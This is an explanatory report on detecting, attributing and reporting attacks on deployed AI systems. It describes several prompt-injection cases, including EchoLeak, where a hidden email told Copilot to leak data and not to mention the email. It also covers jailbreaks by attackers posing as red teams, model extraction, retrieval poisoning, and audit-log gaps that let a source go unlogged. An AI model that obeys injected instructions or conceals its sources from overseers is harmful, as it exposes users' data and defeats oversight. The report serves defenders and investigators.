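# Incident reporting and attribution for attacks on deployed AI systems

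## Attacks on deployed AI systems and the steps to a report

A deployed AI system is one in everyday use, such as a chatbot, a bank's assistant, or a program that sorts a software company's incoming bug reports. Attackers target these systems, as they do other computer systems. Incident reporting means recording what an attacker did and telling those who need to know, such as the system's maker, its customers, a regulator, or other companies that run the same software. Attribution means identifying the attacker. Both practices come from ordinary computer security.

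The usual steps to a report carry over to AI imperfectly. An intruder in an office network usually has to get past a login, and the break-in leaves signs. Many attacks on AI need no break-in, because the attacker types into the same box as everyone else or leaves text where a model will read it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. The participants saw deep uncertainty about what counts as a weakness in an AI system. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may or may not be attacking it. They thought that many security teams lacked the training to spot an attack, and that organisations that did spot one rarely told anybody. Most attacks known at that time came from research, but by 2026 many had occurred outside it.

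### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that asks a language model to score a CV. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. Programmers brought SQL injection, an older attack on databases, under control by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from a single run of text that contains both the employer's instructions and the candidate's. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully cured, and that designers should limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

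What an attacker gains depends on what the model can access. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a European bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a two-cent payment with instructions in its description field. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a phishing message inside the bank's own app. Other attacks steal data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how a researcher at the security firm Radware made ChatGPT leak private text through an email in the user's inbox. The email supplied a set of links, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening them in order. Criminals have started to use hidden instructions too. *Attackers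 Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

Jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules, usually come from the model's user. Providers, the companies that develop models and serve them to others, train their models to refuse certain requests, so the attacker invents a story that makes the request look proper. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-based group, APT31, that posed as a security researcher trying out a tool and directed Google's model Gemini to analyse ways into specific American targets. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* covers a campaign in Latin America in which the attackers allegedly posed as an authorised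 red team, testers who attack a system with its owner's consent. (Nobody has shown that all 400 targets were breached.) Attackers gain help that the model would otherwise refuse, or something to sell. The Google group found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Most of the harm falls on third parties, such as the banks and their customers.

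Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many queries and training another model on them. Companies routinely use this training technique, called distillation, for legitimate purposes, but it becomes extraction when the original model's owner has not agreed. In one campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The breadth of the questions suggested that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack as it happened and, by Google's account, protected the reasoning. Successful extraction gives the attacker a capable model quickly and at a much lower cost, and it harms the provider.

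Poisoning corrupts the data that a system learns from or looks up. A false statement is enough, without any hidden instruction, and the model can mislead people while working as designed. By 2023, as Musser and colleagues noted, researchers had shown that poisoned training data could warp a model's output. Scammers have since made a business of poisoning what models look up. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, September 2026) reports that three Israeli researchers found campaigns that plant false customer-service numbers for 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts appear each day, some on government and university websites. A traveller who asks a chatbot about cancelling a flight gets a false number, calls it and pays a call centre far more than the official fee. Deleting the posts achieves little because cached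 copies still feed the same answers. *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records financial losses among people who called scam numbers shown in Google's AI summaries.

### What counts as an incident

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, offer the most careful definition so far. An AI security incident is an event, or a series of events, that meets two conditions. It affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and it leads to at least one listed harm:

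- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Confidentiality means that information is kept from those without authorisation, integrity means accuracy and completeness, and availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to cause an incident, whether or not anyone has. One vulnerability can lead to many incidents, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

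The Bunq testers found a weakness, and the bank fixed it with their help. Their account describes no customer who lost anything, so there was a vulnerability but no incident. The case in The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* is harder to classify. The security firm Codewall set an AI agent on Lilli, a platform that more than 43,000 McKinsey employees use, and the agent gained read and write access to the live database through a plain SQL injection. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and the standing instructions that control how Lilli answers. McKinsey closed the hole within a day of learning of it, and an outside forensic firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. If that is right, the harm condition is not met, and Lilli too had only a vulnerability. But the absence of evidence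 is only as reliable as the logs behind it, and The Decoder points out that an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's instructions with a single database command and left none of the usual traces.

Suppose a competitor copies a model through paid accounts, a form of extraction, and only the provider's business suffers. This may well meet the definition's harm condition, since its list of harms includes breaches of duties that protect intellectual property, and Google Threat Intelligence Group calls extraction a form of intellectual property theft. But the group also says that extraction does not typically threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services. On that reading, the copying could fall outside the definition of an AI security incident even if the provider lost the product of years of work.

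This reading can be challenged. If the attacker obtains reasoning that the provider deliberately withholds, confidentiality is lost because information has reached someone without authorisation. If the attacker collects only ordinary answers, the result depends on whether an account that breaks the terms of service still counts as authorised. Bieringer and colleagues also ask reporters to record the attacker's intent, and their examples of malicious intent include stealing an AI system and using it without authorisation, which favours counting extraction as an incident. The wording of the definition still leaves the question open, so a provider that would rather not report extraction can cite it in support.

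The scam phone numbers raise the opposite difficulty. They clearly fit the definition, because the answers are inaccurate and people lose money. But when the researchers reported them, Google classed misleading AI-generated information as outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme, and OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Globes adds that most of the impersonated companies also disclaimed responsibility, saying that nobody had breached their systems.

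### Who can see which part of an attack

Besides the attacker, up to four parties can observe an attack. The provider runs the model. A cloud platform supplies the computers and often sells access to several providers' models through its own accounts. The deployer builds a model into its own product or work, as Bunq did. The end user asks the questions. One company can fill several of these roles.

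The end user sees little besides the answer. A Bunq customer would have seen a plausible message in a trusted app, with no sign that a stranger's payment had shaped it. A deployer that keeps records can also see the payment description, the material the assistant fetched, and the actions it took. David C advises deployers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, and to watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

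The model provider receives text from many deployers, so it is best placed to notice the same attack technique used against many of them. But it may be unable to tell which parts of a prompt came from the deployer and which came from an outsider. A cloud platform typically knows who pays, which API keys are in use and how much traffic they carry. How much of the text it keeps depends on its contracts. A provider whose model reaches customers through such a platform may know less about who they are.

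The party harmed by an attack may be unable to see it. Before the letter-by-letter attack on ChatGPT, Radware had found a flaw called ShadowLeak, through which a single email could make ChatGPT's research agent send out the contents of a Gmail inbox. Infosecurity Magazine explains that the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the defences of the user's employer could not observe it. An outside security firm, Straiker, discovered the Latin American bank campaign. According to Business Today, Anthropic revoked the credential that the attackers had been using, and xAI, the maker of Grok, began its own investigation, only after Straiker's discovery.

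### Four measures of a detector

Whoever has the records still needs a way to detect the attacks in them. Suppose a service receives 10,000 queries in a day and 10 of them are attacks. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is an attack, is 0.1 per cent. A detector that flags 9 of the 10 attacks has a true positive rate of 90 per cent. If it also wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate queries, its false positive rate is about 1 per cent.

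| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate queries | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All queries | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact attacks: 9 out of 109, or about 8 per cent. Eleven alarms in twelve are false, from a detector whose error rates sound respectable. With b for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the general formula is

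precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the legitimate traffic dominates the bottom line of the fraction, and even a small false positive rate swamps the attacks.

Google researchers searched for prompt injections on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each. They looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions. Most hits were harmless, including research papers and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. The team had Gemini sort the candidates by intent and then had people check the results. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems off a site, but the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

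A check of this kind measures precision, because it covers only the items the search flagged. It cannot measure the true positive rate, since nobody knows how many injections used wording that the researchers did not search for. Bieringer and colleagues consider catching the largest share of attacks with limited resources one of the field's unsolved problems.

### From attack to shared report

An attack can go through six steps before others learn from it. The system must record it in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it later. A person or a program must notice something odd, and someone competent must review it and decide whether it was an attack. An investigator may then attribute the attack to an operator. The organisation must report it to those entitled to know, and somebody must share the details, in usable form, with others who could face the same attack. The order can vary,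 and an organisation can report an attack without knowing who the attacker is, but an attack that nobody recorded or noticed does not reach the remaining steps.

An attack on Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, illustrates these steps. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's own account. In December 2025 Cline set up a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read every bug report filed by the public and could run commands on the machine that hosted the workflow. Anyone could therefore inject a prompt through the title of a bug report, and from there try to reach the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the vulnerability on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on the report until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one.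 On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorized version of the tool, which installed an unrelated program on users' machines.

The security firm StepSecurity detected the release fourteen minutes after it appeared, according to its report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline took about eight hours to replace it. The company then compared its published releases since December with its records and found one unauthorised version, with a single change. Rizwan rates the impact as low because the extra program was harmless, and it is debatable whether this counts as harm to property under the definition. Cline published an advisory and its post-mortem. The AI Incident Database combined these with other accounts in a public entry, which lists Anthropic among the developers, Cline as a deployer, Cline and its users among the harmed, and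 the attacker as unknown.

Cline had unusually good records because the attack ended in a published software package that anyone could download and compare with the original. When an injection ends in a chat window, the only record is the conversation, if the deployer or the provider kept it.

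## What one interaction and its records can show

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) includes a prompt that approximates ones the company had repeatedly seen other companies use to copy its model Claude. The prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Nothing in it is improper, and a shop manager with a spreadsheet of sales could write the same words and have good reason to want the reasoning. Anthropic treated the prompt as a sign of extraction only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

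The strength of one such prompt as evidence depends on how much more common it is among attackers' queries than among ordinary users'. Even if the data-analyst wording were twenty times as common in attackers' queries, roughly 98 per cent of the queries with that wording would be legitimate if only 0.1 per cent of all queries came from attackers. Investigators therefore use statistical tests over many queries. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers, makes the related point about proof that someone who extracts a model uses the system exactly as its makers intended, only on a larger scale and with more sophisticated queries.

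### Research that could heal or harm

In biology, even a complete conversation may not reveal what the user wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that involved Claude. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The applicants proposed to study viral genes that disable the host's immune defences, and to confirm that deleting one of them weakens the virus. Anthropic notes that such knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or enhance the gene's function. Its classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, did not block the work, which was explicitly about weakening the virus.

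Two other cases concerned venoms and toxins. In one, a researcher looking for new painkillers and antidepressants built a catalogue of venom molecules that covered both pain relief and paralysis. The classifier let most of this work proceed, as intended, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields like these, so it cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm.

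The user may not know the purpose of their work either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so an honest answer from one of them would have misled a reviewer. Openly malicious requests are easier to recognise, but they tend to come from less sophisticated actors.

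Much of Anthropic's suspicion came from details other than the scientific questions. One grant application appeared to describe civilian research but placed the work at a military institute. Several users reached Claude through resellers or disguised network routes, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. These facts justify a closer look, but they do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

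In both toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because the users had evaded its regional restrictions. Account records can establish this regardless of the research's purpose. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation of the rest of the evidence.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that judging a user's history worked better than judging queries one at a time. With the stronger of two classifiers, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 71 to 86 per cent. Attackers could still evade the history-based method.

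### What each record can establish

To confirm a suspected attack, an investigator has to rebuild the interaction from records. Microsoft (2026) warns that abuse of prompts can leave no obvious trace and can go unnoticed without proper logging. Its own assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a useful example because its logs are documented in detail. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats. Each interaction creates an entry in an audit log, which automatically records who did what and when.

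The text of the prompt and the answer shows what the user asked and what came back, but not why the user asked. The audit log does not contain that text. Microsoft's guide to the log lists an identifier for each message and a flag for a suspected jailbreak, and its guide for customers who build their own agents confirms that the log holds only the transcript's identifier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found the text in compliance records in the user's mailbox, partly encoded but easy to decode. According to TechInformed, a playbook that Microsoft published for investigators in June 2026 treats a positive jailbreak flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack.

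Retrieved documents matter most when prompt injection is suspected. Copilot's log records which files, emails and other items the assistant opened, whether it read or changed them, and whether a filter detected an injection in any of them. Such an entry can show that the model had a suspicious email in its context when it answered, but not that the email influenced the answer. The investigator also needs the email itself, and the identifier in the log is of little use if someone has deleted the email. If the model read a public web page, the page's owner may have changed it since.

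Tool calls, the commands and requests that a model sends to other software, are evidence of the model's actions. Whoever runs the tool usually holds the record. For an agent installed on a computer, that may be the computer's owner. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes an intruder who ran two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a server he had broken into. The server's owner found the working folder and passed it to the research group OALABS. It held more than 1,000 sessions, including prompts, tool calls and the models' reasoning, as well as the intruder's CV with his real name. OALABS at first suspected that the CV had been planted, which was reasonable because anyone who controls a machine can alter the logs on it. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises companies to preserve agent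 logs, tool records and prompt histories, and warns that AI-assisted intruders can tamper with evidence.

Investigators need the model's version to know which system to test. Copilot's log includes the model's name, version and publisher, but only the provider controls a commercial model, and it may have retired that version. The system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model, can change just as easily. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends recording its version too, so that investigators know which rules applied at the time.

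Account data, such as login details and network addresses, identifies an account but not necessarily a person. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a company's API key, the credential that a program uses to call a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The billing records would have identified that company. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so the people who wrote those requests probably did not know that Claude would receive them. Some agents require no login, and TechInformed notes that their activity may be harder to tie to a named user.

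Some of an interaction's records can disappear before others. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit logs for 180 days by default, depending on the customer's licence and settings. It keeps logs of other companies' AI applications for the same period, but only for customers who have turned on a paid option. Holders of emails, stored conversations and local agents' logs set their own retention rules. Losing records hinders investigations of slow attacks the most. The Legal 500 points out that someone may have poisoned a model's training data weeks or months before anyone notices odd behaviour.

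### Replaying the prompt

With ordinary software, an investigator can often repeat the input, see the same fault, and confirm that a repair has removed it. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents explains that this method is unreliable with a language model, because the same prompt may produce a different output tomorrow. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different choice early in an answer can change everything after it.

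A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. If an injection succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, the chance that n independent replays all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it works 5 per cent of the time, 20 replays will all fail about 36 per cent of the time, and it takes 59 replays to bring that chance below 5 per cent. An attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people does not need a high success rate. OpenAI closed the report about scam phone numbers as not reproducible, but replays of a real attack can also fail.

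The formula also assumes that everything except chance has stayed the same, and it rarely has. The provider may have updated the model or its filters, the deployer may have rewritten the system prompt, and the user's mailbox will have new emails. Repairs on a provider's own servers make this problem worse for customers, who have no copy of the unrepaired service on which to test a suspicion. For example, the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that customers don't need to do anything about a flaw in Copilot.

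A successful replay shows that a document could have caused an answer, but not that it did so in the original incident. Investigators can learn more by running the same question many times with the suspect document and many times without it. If the strange output appears in 30 out of 100 runs with the document and in none without it, the document is very probably the cause. If it appears about equally often either way, investigators should suspect an ordinary model error.

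### Records that nobody kept

Some records are missing because the provider has signed a zero-data-retention contract, under which it agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to want this, but it also helps people who want to hide what they are doing. In the first of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic offers no service, and used a zero-retention channel to conceal what they were asking. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming outside that channel, and much of what Anthropic learned about the platform seems to have come from that use. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic now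 argues that providers need at least basic records to offer advanced biological capabilities safely.

Retaining conversations creates risks for others as well as the provider. Attackers can steal the stored conversations, as the exposure of 46.5 million chat messages at McKinsey showed, and courts can demand them. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's warning that records of the files Copilot opened could widen the search for evidence in a lawsuit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Microsoft acknowledges that privacy defaults such as minimal logging and anonymised inputs limit the evidence available later, and advises organisations to decide how to balance privacy against evidence before an incident.

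The Isle of Man's centre suggests two compromises. An organisation can store a prompt with personal details and secrets masked, or it can store a hash of the prompt with the time, user and model. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing a single character of the text produces a different hash, and reconstructing an unknown email from its hash is impractical. Investigators can therefore use a hash to check whether a text they already have matches the stored prompt, but it does little to help them discover a new attack. Redaction preserves more, but it may mask the password or account number that would have shown what leaked.

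A deployer without its own records depends on the provider's. The Legal 500 warns that the contract between them may say nothing about help with a forensic investigation.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send out confidential data. The group named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and both parties disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the case in *EchoLeak* and called it the first real-world exploit of its kind. However, only the researchers are known to have used it, and Microsoft said no customers were affected, so it was a vulnerability and not an incident.

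The email would sit in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that caused it to open the message. The email's instructions read like a request to the human recipient, and Microsoft's injection filter let them through. They also said not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer did not cite it. The data left as soon as the answer appeared on screen, without the employee clicking on anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

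Suppose an attacker had used EchoLeak against a company in April 2025, and the company's unpublished figures then reached a competitor. Microsoft recommends that investigators first establish who used the AI service and when, then look at what the service opened, and consider alerts only in that context.

The audit log would lead to an employee whose account was used to ask Copilot about the figures. The first alternative to rule out is that the account was stolen. Sign-in records showing the employee's usual device and location would make theft less likely, unless the thief had taken over the device. The list of opened files would not help. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Copilot retrieves only what the user is already authorised to see, and a thief with the employee's login would have the same access. The volume of activity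 might help, since Microsoft's playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events in an hour from one user as worth checking, but it warns that heavy users and automated workflows can also reach that number.

The log should also show that Copilot opened an email from outside the company. That alone is weak evidence of an attack, because an assistant that searches a mailbox will open many harmless emails. The investigator would have to read the email, and might still take it for an odd request to a colleague. Ravia concedes that this ambiguity makes such emails inherently difficult to detect. The log's injection flag would probably be negative, since the email had got past the filter, so a negative flag would not show that the email was harmless.

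The stored answer would be the most valuable record. If it contained a link with the company's figures embedded in it, model error would be a poor explanation. Models do invent links, but an invented link would be unlikely to carry confidential figures to a server that an outsider controls. The investigator would need network records to confirm that the data left. Reddy and Gujral explain that the data travelled through one of Microsoft's own services, so the company's records might show only an ordinary connection to Microsoft, while Microsoft and the attacker would hold the remaining records.

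| Record | Prompt injection | Model error | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in data | Usual device and place | Usual device and place | Often an unfamiliar device or place |
| Prompt | Ordinary work question | Ordinary work question | Questions outside the employee's work |
| Opened items | Include an outsider's email with instructions | Nothing that asks for the strange output | Files that the thief wanted |
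| Answer | Company data embedded in an outside address | Invented or garbled content | A normal answer to the thief's question |
| Replays with and without the email | Strange output only with it | Strange output either way | No strange output to explain |

The log might have had no entry for the email. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that in July 2025 Pistachio researcher Zack Korman noticed that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log recording that the file had been opened. This happened when a user asked Copilot not to link to the file, and it could also happen by chance. Another researcher had reported the problem about a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 but told Pistachio that it did not plan to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros then tried a similar request and found that the log now listed the files.

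Nobody has shown that this gap affected EchoLeak. Korman tested files, not emails, and asking Copilot to omit a link is not quite the same as asking it not to mention an email. But the gap was open throughout the months when EchoLeak worked, and both his test and EchoLeak involved asking Copilot to leave the source out of its answer. If the log had omitted the email, it would have shown an employee opening confidential figures shortly before they leaked and no sign of an outsider, and the company might well have blamed the employee. The stored answer could still have shown that data went to an outside address, but not what had caused it. If the company had the email but not the answer, it would know that someone had tried an injection, but not whether it had worked.

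Customers who wanted to check whether they had been affected had less than six months to do so, using a log that Microsoft had not told them might be incomplete. On 11 June 2025, a log with the default 180 days of retention reached back to mid-December 2024, far enough to cover the months since Aim Labs' discovery. By the end of November 2025, every entry from before the repair would have expired. Microsoft may well be right that no customers were affected, since it can see server records that customers cannot.

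## Finding coordinated attacks across many accounts

When individual prompts look harmless, a provider can still examine them together in a traffic window, which is all the queries that an account or group of accounts sends over a set period. If someone copies a model through hundreds of accounts, each account may look like an ordinary customer, but together they may ask far more algebra questions, for example, than customers normally do. The provider rarely has examples of the attack it is looking for, but it has a long record of past traffic, most of it legitimate, and can test whether a new window differs from that record by more than chance would explain.

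### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model*, built such a test from a standard statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). An embedding model first converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A function k, called the kernel, then gives any two lists a similarity score, which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 for very different ones. With m queries x from past traffic and n queries y from the new window, the statistic is

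MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a query with itself. The formula adds the average similarity among past queries to the average similarity within the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. For an ordinary window, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average is 0.30 among past queries, 0.40 within a window containing only extraction queries, and 0.28 between the two. The result is 0.30 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.14.

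Ordinary queries in the same window dilute this signal. If a fraction ρ of the window is hostile, the expected score is ρ² times the score of a fully hostile window. In the example, it drops from 0.14 to 0.0014 when 10 per cent of the queries are hostile, and to 0.00035 when 5 per cent are. Legitimate windows also differ from each other by chance, so the provider needs a threshold that separates a small real difference from a random one.

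Liu and colleagues set the threshold from legitimate traffic alone. They drew 1,000 pairs of batches from past queries, calculated MMD² for each pair, and used the 95th percentile as the threshold. To score a new window, they compared it with 20 batches of past queries and averaged the results. Since the procedure uses no attack data, a provider could apply it to extraction methods nobody has seen before.

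The researchers tested the detector on fourteen pairings of attack and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods. One generates medical questions, and others use text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news articles, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions that people had asked a chatbot. Each window held 1,500 queries, and the researchers set aside a fifth of the normal queries to measure false positives.

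The detector caught 59.0 per cent of windows in which 5 per cent of the queries were hostile, 93.7 per cent at a hostile share of 10 per cent, and all of them at 25 per cent or more. It flagged 0.3 per cent of the legitimate windows, although a threshold at the 95th percentile would normally produce about 5 per cent false positives. The rate was lower because the threshold came from single comparisons, whereas each window's score was an average over 20 comparisons and so varied less. With only one comparison per window, false positives rose to 5.3 per cent.

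A competing method, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of past traffic, caught more of the most diluted attacks (70.5 per cent at a hostile share of 5 per cent), but it also flagged 14.2 per cent of legitimate windows. PRADA, an older detector designed for attacks on image classifiers, performed about as well as chance in its original form. It raised alarms on 51.6 per cent of legitimate users' query streams and 49.0 per cent of attackers'.

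Detection depends heavily on window size. In five of the pairings, when 5 per cent of queries were hostile, the MMD detector caught 1.2 per cent of attacks with windows of 100 queries and 74.4 per cent with windows of 1,500. A diluted attack therefore runs for some time before a provider has enough queries to detect it.

### The same test on real chat logs

Liu and colleagues drew their legitimate test windows from the same datasets that had set the threshold. A working service cannot count on that match, because its customers' interests change from month to month. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used past weeks of real traffic to set thresholds for later weeks. The traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Khilar treated each disguised network address as an account. Khilar then inserted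 simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each hostile account sent about as many queries as a typical user, so its volume did not reveal it.

Khilar set the MMD test to raise false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks without an attack, but it raised them in 11.6 per cent. A provider that tests its traffic weekly would get about six false alarms a year instead of one every two years. The test detected 60 per cent of campaigns made of generated maths problems and 32 per cent of those made of programming tasks, but only 1 per cent of those that used a broad mixture of instructions.

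| | Liu and colleagues | Khilar |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate traffic | Random draws from fixed sets of queries | Whole weeks of real conversations |
| Source of the threshold | The same sets of queries | Earlier weeks |
| Intended false alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Measured false alarm rate | 0.3% | 11.6% |
| Hostile share | 5% to 100% of queries | 14% to 50% of accounts |

Khilar changed the embedding model and sample sizes from the earlier experiment and used a simpler kernel, so some of the gap may come from those choices. But most of the other detectors Khilar tried on the same weeks also exceeded their intended rate, with false alarms in 2.9 to 14.2 per cent of weeks. This suggests that the main cause is the traffic rather than anything peculiar to MMD.

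Khilar also chose thresholds with hindsight, so that exactly 1 per cent of attack-free weeks would trigger an alarm. The MMD test still detected 58 per cent of the maths campaigns at such a threshold, so it does pick up a real difference. But a provider has to choose the threshold before it knows what next month's legitimate traffic will look like.

### The most coordinated group of ordinary users

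Ordinary users also act in groups. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. Drawing individual queries at random from past traffic to set a threshold breaks up these groups and makes the threshold too low. Khilar therefore recommends setting it from whole weeks of past traffic.

Khilar's central idea is that a campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users in the same week. Suppose a detector scores every group of accounts and raises an alarm when the highest score passes a threshold. If the provider will tolerate a false alarm rate of α, the threshold must be high enough that the top-scoring legitimate group exceeds it in no more than a fraction α of weeks. Khilar calls this level the benign-coordination barrier. A provider can measure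 it without having seen an attack, but must keep measuring it, because one of Khilar's indicators of coordination among ordinary users doubled between two periods of the same chat logs.

In the worst case for the provider, a legitimate group's queries follow the same statistical distribution as the campaign's, so any test raises an alarm equally often for both. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks. A test that detects the campaign with probability P then raises false alarms in at least P × π of all weeks. This rate must not exceed α, so the probability of detection, called the test's power, is at most α/π.

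With α at 1 per cent and a matching group in one week out of five (π = 20 per cent), a provider can detect at most 5 per cent of such campaigns. To detect half of them, it would have to accept false alarms in at least 10 per cent of weeks. A better algorithm cannot change these limits if it uses only the queries. When matching groups are rare, the bound may not limit detection at all. With α still at 1 per cent, it permits a power of 100 per cent at π = 1 per cent.

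Most campaigns probably differ at least slightly from legitimate traffic, so a provider that keeps watching can accumulate evidence. Khilar uses a classic result to estimate that the best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average to detect a campaign. D is the relative entropy, which measures the average evidence from one week of a campaign. It is zero if weeks with and without the campaign have the same distribution of scores.

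Take a detector that reports only whether there was an alarm, and that raises one in 1 per cent of ordinary weeks and 20 per cent of weeks with a campaign. Then

D = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) ≈ 0.43

Since ln(100) is about 4.6, the wait is about 11 weeks. If the detector raised an alarm in half of the campaign's weeks, the wait would be about three weeks. If it raised an alarm in only 5 per cent of them, the wait would be about 112 weeks. Real waits may well be longer, because the formula assumes that weeks are independent, that the campaign continues unchanged, and that the provider knows how scores are distributed in weeks with and without a campaign.

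The attacker keeps every answer collected before an alarm is raised. Khilar trained a small model on the data that an undisguised maths campaign would have gathered. One week of data raised the model's score on a set of school maths problems by 8.8 percentage points, and three weeks raised it by 12.7. Khilar's most cautious procedure took three weeks to raise an alarm even for this obvious campaign, because it limits how much evidence any single week can contribute.

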